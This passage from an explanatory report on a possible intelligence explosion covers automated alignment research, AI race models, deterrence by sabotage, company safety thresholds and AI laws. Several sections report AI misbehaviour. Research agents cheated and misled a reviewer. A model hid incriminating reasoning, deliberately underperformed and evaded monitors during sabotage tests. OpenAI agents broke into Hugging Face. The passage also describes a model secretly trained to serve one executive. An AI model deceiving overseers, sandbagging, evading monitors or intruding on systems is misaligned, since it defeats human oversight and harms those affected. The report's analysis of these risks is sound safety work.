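For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

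But the humans were at a disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

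In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, as automated researchers would have to do repeatedly during an intelligence explosion. It spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on this audit, so the result provides little evidence about failures that the audit does not cover.

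This limit applies to the whole approach. If nobody has noticed a failure, the agents have no benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days. Researchers could then test far fewer remedies, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. That would be asymmetric acceleration within AI research.

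Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) of Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He separates running experiments from conceptual research, which includes deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it. He thinks AI will soon be able to run many of the experiments. But designing the measurements is often the hardest part, and he thinks AI could automate the rest of the experimental work without being able to design the measurements.

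### AI checking AI

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the results they reported came from cheating. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so if the model had a flaw that made it both cheat in a certain way and overlook that kind of cheating, the 2.4% would be too low.

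The problem would be much more serious if AI systems had to judge whether their successors were safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Each generation of AI would do the research that shows the next one is safe. The plan requires the first generation to be trustworthy and every later assessment to be sound. For illustration, if each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%.

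Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no misaligned system deliberately sabotaged the research. Alignment research involves judgements that people often get wrong and cannot easily check, such as whether good behaviour in a test means a model will behave well when it has real power. If people reward AI systems for research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people do not notice.

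Combining many results could also create false confidence. Suppose five studies all suggest a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on the same assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 10. Copies of one AI system share their training and may therefore make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies by these copies might provide much less evidence than they seem to.

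Human scientists also make shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot safely rely on later evidence to correct such mistakes, because a company that wrongly judged a model to be safe might release it before anyone found the error. Their argument is weaker if AI improves gradually enough for researchers to learn from smaller accidents first.

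Better weak-to-strong supervision might partly solve the problem. Anthropic hopes that methods developed on tasks with clear answers could train automated researchers to do work that is harder to judge. But people would still need to know whether the training had worked on the harder work, and they could not find out simply by scoring it.

One way to monitor an AI system that does research is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In September 2026, OpenAI found that this had become harder with GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed badly without being caught, or evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage.

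Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it does not show that Astra does this without being told to. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of more serious misbehaviour as they did for the predecessor. But fewer flags are less reassuring when a model is better at hiding its misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment without relying on reading the model's reasoning.

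People can still check much of the work themselves. Wen and colleagues understood and verified their agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect such work to become harder to check if developers reward AI systems only for research results, and they suggest also training the systems to produce work that people can follow.

### What can be left until later

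People can leave AI to search for remedies to alignment failures they already know how to measure. They can also leave AI most of the work on technologies that will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, such as nanotechnology, although MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

The tests for judging those remedies have to be ready before automated researchers start work, because the researchers will optimise whatever the tests measure. By then, the first AI systems that do the research also have to be aligned, and people have to be trained to check the research without relying on those systems. Agreements to share power have to be made before anyone knows who will win, and governments need to be able to use advanced AI before they depend on its advice.

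Deferred safety work also needs compute that a company could otherwise use to make its AI more capable. Companies would have to reserve enough compute for safety, and might have to slow their other research until the safety work was finished.

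## Would humanity be at a disadvantage, or only those who fall behind?

A company that slows its research to finish safety work gives its competitors time to overtake it, and a country that restrains all its companies gives other countries the same chance. Many people therefore think the main danger in an intelligence explosion is being behind when it happens, which is a reason to speed up. Others see a reason to slow down, because they think the main danger is that AI systems will escape human control, and the country that built them would then lose as much as everyone else.

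A government can reasonably fear both losing to a rival and losing control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that holding back gives it a 40% chance of beating its rival and a 10% chance that whoever wins loses control, while racing raises these chances to 60% and 30%. Suppose it values its own success at 1 and a loss of control at 0. If it thinks a rival's success would be just as bad as a loss of control, racing is worth 0.42 and holding back 0.36. If it values a rival's success at 0.5, racing is worth 0.56 and holding back 0.63. Two governments that agree about the risks could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how bad losing to a rival would be.

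### When a lead becomes decisive

Losing to a rival would be worst if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the circumstances. Technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and an actor that can destroy others may still be far from able to rule them. For example, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy a rival's cities, but it cannot safely give orders to a rival that can retaliate.

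*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. At the first level, AI might give a state a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck another country's infrastructure. The state could then bully much of the world, but its rivals would still have their nuclear weapons. At the second, AI could also find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, so the state might be able to destroy those weapons before anyone used them. Nobody could then resist it.

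Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. An online reading group on Bostrom's book had already debated this example in a discussion that KatjaGrace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Some participants pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that an AI system could find human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. The conquest shows that a small group can defeat an empire, but it is weak evidence that better technology alone is enough.

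In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how far ahead a single company would have to be to gain a decisive advantage. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than to let it seize theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but he saw little reason to expect slower progress to do so.

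### How acceleration changes a lead

An intelligence explosion could make a short lead much more valuable. Once the leading developer has been moving at ten times today's pace for six months, a six-month lead over its rival equals five years of progress at today's pace.

The lead would grow gradually. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues described earlier, software first doubles in efficiency after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. When the rival fully automates its research, the leader's software is about 2.6 times as efficient as the rival's. When the leader reaches ten times its original pace, almost a year later, its software is nearly 40 times as efficient. But the rival is still only six months behind. If the leader's progress levels off, the rival can catch up in six months, so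 the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

Open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, so the estimate also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States. It could be misleading, though, because developers in both countries may have better unreleased systems.

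For the same reason, outsiders cannot easily tell how far apart the leading American developers are. Their positions can also change quickly, and METR thinks Anthropic's recent acceleration may partly be catch-up with its competitors.

Rivals have several ways to stay close to the leader. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss an argument that each advance at the frontier takes more computing power than the last, while followers can catch up cheaply by training their own models on the leader's outputs. A rival government could also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five protects against the most determined attacks by powerful states. A thief would still need enough chips and skilled staff to use and improve the model.

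Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single advance would be decisive. A country with AI at level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. It would also have to turn its better software into military power, which may depend on how many drones and other weapons its factories can make. An intelligence explosion confined to software could therefore create an enormous lead in AI but a much smaller one in war, except in areas such as cyberattack, where the weapons are software.

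### A model of the race

Developers who expected a lead to be decisive would have a reason to take risks even if they were wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. Each team in the model has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

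A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 2, it helps only as much as moving up half the range.

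Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable either team is. Winning is then worth 0.9 to each team, and losing is worth nothing. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.009 to its expected value. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, which subtracts 0.005. The team gains about 0.004 overall, and the other team has the same incentive to cut its safety.

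The gain and the loss become equal at a safety level of 0.5, where both are 0.005. Below that, a team would do better to add precautions. Both teams therefore settle at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Competition leaves each team with a 25% chance of building a successful AI, even though neither has made a mistake. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a 50% chance.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster in other cases:

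| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher µ. Extra teams raise the risk in every pair of rows above, though not when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take large risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

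A team that knows it is weak can compete only by cutting precautions. When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it took more precautions, the second team would benefit from taking fewer and overtaking it.

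### What drives the result

Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the first team to finish takes everything. If several developers could succeed one after another, or if followers could catch up later, a team would gain less by cutting precautions to finish first.

The model also assumes that all safety work slows a developer down. In practice, some precautions help, since customers want reliable products and a company cannot make good use of research agents that cheat. Teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers might think they had chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the true level was 0.6.

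The result about knowledge is a poor argument for secrecy. Teams in the model are safest when they don't know even their own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that situation. Companies that can now measure how fast their models are improving cannot return to that ignorance. Teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and the three authors recognise that secrecy makes trust harder to build. If developers could agree on a minimum level of safety and check each other's compliance, knowledge might reduce the risk.

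A simpler model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

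They argue that a race is so dangerous that its value to each country should fall from 2 to 1. That alone doesn't change either country's best choice, because 1 is still better than 0. But if a country that raced alone might also lose control of its AI, so that racing alone was worth only 2, each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. The obstacle would then be mistrust instead of conflicting interests. If a race between the two would probably lead to extinction, which might be much worse than living under a rival, a country could have reason to hold back even if its rival did not.

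### Seizing power from within

Even in a country that wins the race, most citizens may gain nothing. Would-be dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers to enforce orders, officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, and a coup fails if enough do. Chan and colleagues warn that if governments automate these jobs, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to take or keep power.

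This could happen in several ways. A head of government might commission a military AI system that obeys one person instead of the law. An engineer at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve the company's chief executive, and government departments might then adopt it without detecting this. A small group might keep the best system to itself and use it to plan, break into computers and find the arguments most likely to persuade particular judges or generals.

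An intelligence explosion would make all of these easier. Officials can normally consult experts about as able as those advising a company or a president, but they might have no comparable advice if one group's AI were several years ahead. An attempted coup could also increase the danger from misaligned AI, because the plotters would have to give AI systems a great deal of power and would want few other people to supervise them.

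To limit this danger, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. But this may increase the danger from racing. In the cases with high enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, merging five teams into two would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%, but it would also leave fewer organisations able to resist the winner. Countries could reduce this trade-off by keeping several independent developers and making them all follow the same safety rules.

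### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will restrain one another even without an agreement. If a rival's AI project succeeds, the rival could dominate other states, and if it fails, an uncontrolled AI system could harm everyone. Every major power therefore has a reason to sabotage a rival project that comes close to superintelligence. If each expects sabotage from the others, none should attempt such a project. The researchers call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

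Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly damage training runs through insiders or hackers, as the computer virus Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think the later steps will probably be unnecessary.

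Hendrycks and colleagues' case relies on sabotage being easier than defence. States cannot protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. Rivals could also interfere during construction. To make deterrence more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They intend the standoff to give states time to make such arrangements and do not intend it to last for decades.

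The comparison with nuclear weapons has important weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act on uncertain intelligence before its rival has finished. Spies might not notice a software-driven intelligence explosion begin, because the same data centre could serve customers one day and run automated research the next. There may also be no clear point at which an ordinary project becomes an intolerable one.

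Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sabotage is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong by accident. But a government might mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate, or mistake an attack for a fault and not be deterred. Sabotage that damaged a model's training could also make the model less predictable without making it much less capable. And if the leader's AI became much better at computer security, rivals might lose the ability to sabotage it just when they most wanted to.

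The later steps could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and fear that AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If a country thought AI had revealed the locations of its missiles and submarines, it might feel pressure to strike before it lost them. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to discover a false alarm or call each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than a race, but they put more hope in cooperation.

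Frightened governments might therefore plausibly sabotage each other, but nobody has shown that this arrangement would be stable. The history that Hendrycks and colleagues cite supports both points. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which shows that leaders do consider such attacks. But it did not carry one out, and China became a nuclear power in 1964.

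### Racing, holding back and spending a lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that restraint would give America's rivals the lead, though his company profits when developers build faster. Their case is strongest if China would continue whatever the United States did and would use a decisive advantage to spread authoritarian rule. In that case, an American slowdown would change who built advanced AI first without making it safer.

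Supporters of racing can also argue that faster progress helps with safety, since researchers can use powerful models as assistants and learn more from them than from weak ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to use each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrived. To make up for this, they would have to use the time at least twice as productively.

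Some opponents of restraint weaken their own case. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" position whose supporters reject safety tests because testing might let China win, but also oppose limits on selling advanced chips to China. If whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, selling a rival the equipment it needs to catch up makes little sense. If leadership matters less than that, then losing some of the lead to safety tests also matters less.

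Those who think nobody can win a race to uncontrolled AI point to risks that all countries share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems because competitors would fall behind without them. Better alignment would directly remove only the first. Addressing the others depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which a race would leave less time to develop.

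Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments in a race might accept a risk of losing control above 10%. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war, and officials might reason about AI the same way. By contrast, when scientists developing the first atomic bomb feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton considered a chance of more than three in a million too high.

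The argument against racing does not establish that one country should stop alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will, but they argue that such certainty is unjustified because a country's own behaviour influences whether its rival races. In July 2025, they did not think the United States and China were yet racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. Restraint would therefore work best with verified international agreements or some other way for each country to see what the other is doing.

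A third group wants the leader to stay ahead but use part of its lead to make AI safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but that developers also need to slow down enough to build it safely, Common Dreams reported. He said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

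The race model gives this approach some support, because a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions when the teams know each other's capabilities. But a leader that wants to stay ahead can delay only as long as its lead lasts. Six weeks is about a third of the estimated four-month gap between closed and open models. Even the full four months would be too short for safeguards that take years to build, unless the leader could lengthen its lead, for example by protecting its models from theft.

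A company's lead can also be shorter than its country's. Suppose an American developer is a year ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor but only a month ahead of another American company. If it delays for two months, the United States is still ahead of China, but the developer has fallen behind its American competitor. It therefore has little reason to delay for safety unless its American competitors have to do the same.

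## What controls exist now?

No federal law makes American AI companies slow down together. In December 2026, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WPXI, that Congress was discussing several bills but had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Some controls would still be in place if an intelligence explosion began now. The leading companies have published rules about automated AI research, the European Union and some American states have passed laws, and governments have made voluntary arrangements with companies and with each other. Most of these help people observe AI development, and very few would limit or stop it.

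### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that defines capability levels, called thresholds, and lists what the company will do when its models reach them. All three frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that the company's models can reach in two ways. The first is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed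 much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double that rate, one year would bring two ninefold improvements, or about an 81-fold improvement in total.

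For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans to explore unusual ways to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers, test the models' alignment, and publish the findings for outside review. None of these measures limits the speed of research.

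Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. At the threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even governments could not steal its models for catastrophic purposes, that its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might have done much of the research behind this argument and be able to tamper with the evidence. But it will not promise to meet the standard alone, and has made commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

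The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security for the model. A model reaches the upper one, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

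This is the clearest promise to stop in the three frameworks, but it applies late. A company moving at four times its 2024 pace would not have met the speed condition. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has reached a threshold, on the advice of an internal group, and they may relax the requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The promise may also change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned to revise its rules.

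The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the company gives no figure. It reaches the second if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind then increases its security and reviews the case for the model's safety. Since 2025, it has intended these reviews to cover large-scale use inside the company as well as public releases.

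Each company judges its own compliance, and usually the only penalty for a breach is embarrassment. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension may have been sensible, but it shows that a company can respond to a missed commitment by loosening it. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches internally, through channels the company expanded in February 2026.

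### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that commits it to less. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

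The reason Anthropic gives is that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so it is no substitute for a commitment. Anthropic's argument shows why a promise to stop alone might require a large sacrifice and achieve little. But a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour is useful only if the company can tell what they are doing, and one uncooperative competitor may be enough to release the company from its promise.

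Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes regular risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of its directors. Since April, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

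### Anthropic's threshold in practice

Anthropic has come close enough to its threshold to test how such thresholds work. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold for AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published the same month. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

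Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research before publishing its August *Risk Report* (2026), according to the report's contents list. The report covers two especially capable models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

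In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

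The wording of the threshold makes such disagreements likely. It is met if Anthropic expects progress to double and finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, even without proof that AI has doubled progress. METR's later estimate of the acceleration is so uncertain that progress could be on either side of the threshold. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said she thought the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic has now reportedly said the same in its stock market filing.

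METR's doubts became public 113 days after the date of the models it had assessed. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in about seven and a half months. Crossing the line would not have required Anthropic to stop either. Its decision to delay the main training of its next model was voluntary.

Anthropic also controls how much outside reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But Anthropic made heavy deletions from METR's larger study of acceleration. Companies can therefore find an outside review credible and useful without letting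 the public check it.

### Laws

The law adds deadlines and fines. The main duties on developers of the most capable models under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Development of frontier models by a large company |
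| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish safety rules and report incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
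| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with a turnover of $40 billion could face a penalty of up to $1.2 billion in the European Union, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. These powers could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but would not necessarily stop the developer from using it for research elsewhere.

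Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and send the AI Office a report before they release a model. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and find another way to show that it does.

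California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which could include ignoring its threshold for automated research. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company also faces less risk of a fine if its promises are vague, which may discourage companies from setting clear limits.

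Nat Purser, who advocates audits, told the Associated Press that several US states have begun passing AI laws aggressively. WPXI reports that members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. A federal law could extend the states' rules to every large American developer or replace them with weaker ones.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Most AI rules concern products that reach the public. But during an intelligence explosion, the most important models might never leave the companies that built them. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways such models could escape oversight under American and European rules.

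It may be unclear whether a law applies to a model before release. For example, an explanatory passage in the AI Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that spent six months using an unreleased model to design its successor could argue that it was only doing research, while a regulator could reply that the model was too dangerous to exclude.

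Assessments also go out of date. SB 53 goes further than most laws by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But at ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. A developer might improve its research agents many times between summaries.

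Regulators know far less than the companies. They can't ask about a model until they know it exists, and they usually depend on its developer to tell them. Even METR, which had far more access than a regulator normally has, remained uncertain about what had caused Anthropic's acceleration.

Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore describe its safety procedures in full without revealing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving. Some companies publish such figures voluntarily, but each chooses what to measure, so outsiders cannot easily compare one company's figures with another's.

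### Promises between companies and governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no level of AI capability that would trigger it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

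The accord might still have some effect, because companies that invite auditors in may find problems their own staff missed, and a later law could make the same practices mandatory. In December, WPXI said the accord left open the possibility of regulation, although Trump has opposed measures that might hinder the industry. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

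The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the next exchange was due by November.

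The channel could help prevent the kind of mistake that makes deterrence by sabotage dangerous. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers without orders, the United States could quickly explain that the attack was unintended. But China would have to believe the explanation, and the channel gives neither country a way to inspect the other's data centres. Neither the channel nor the dialogue by itself commits either side to limit automated AI research.

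### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a real emergency tested some of these controls, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and press reports, events unfolded in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
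| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
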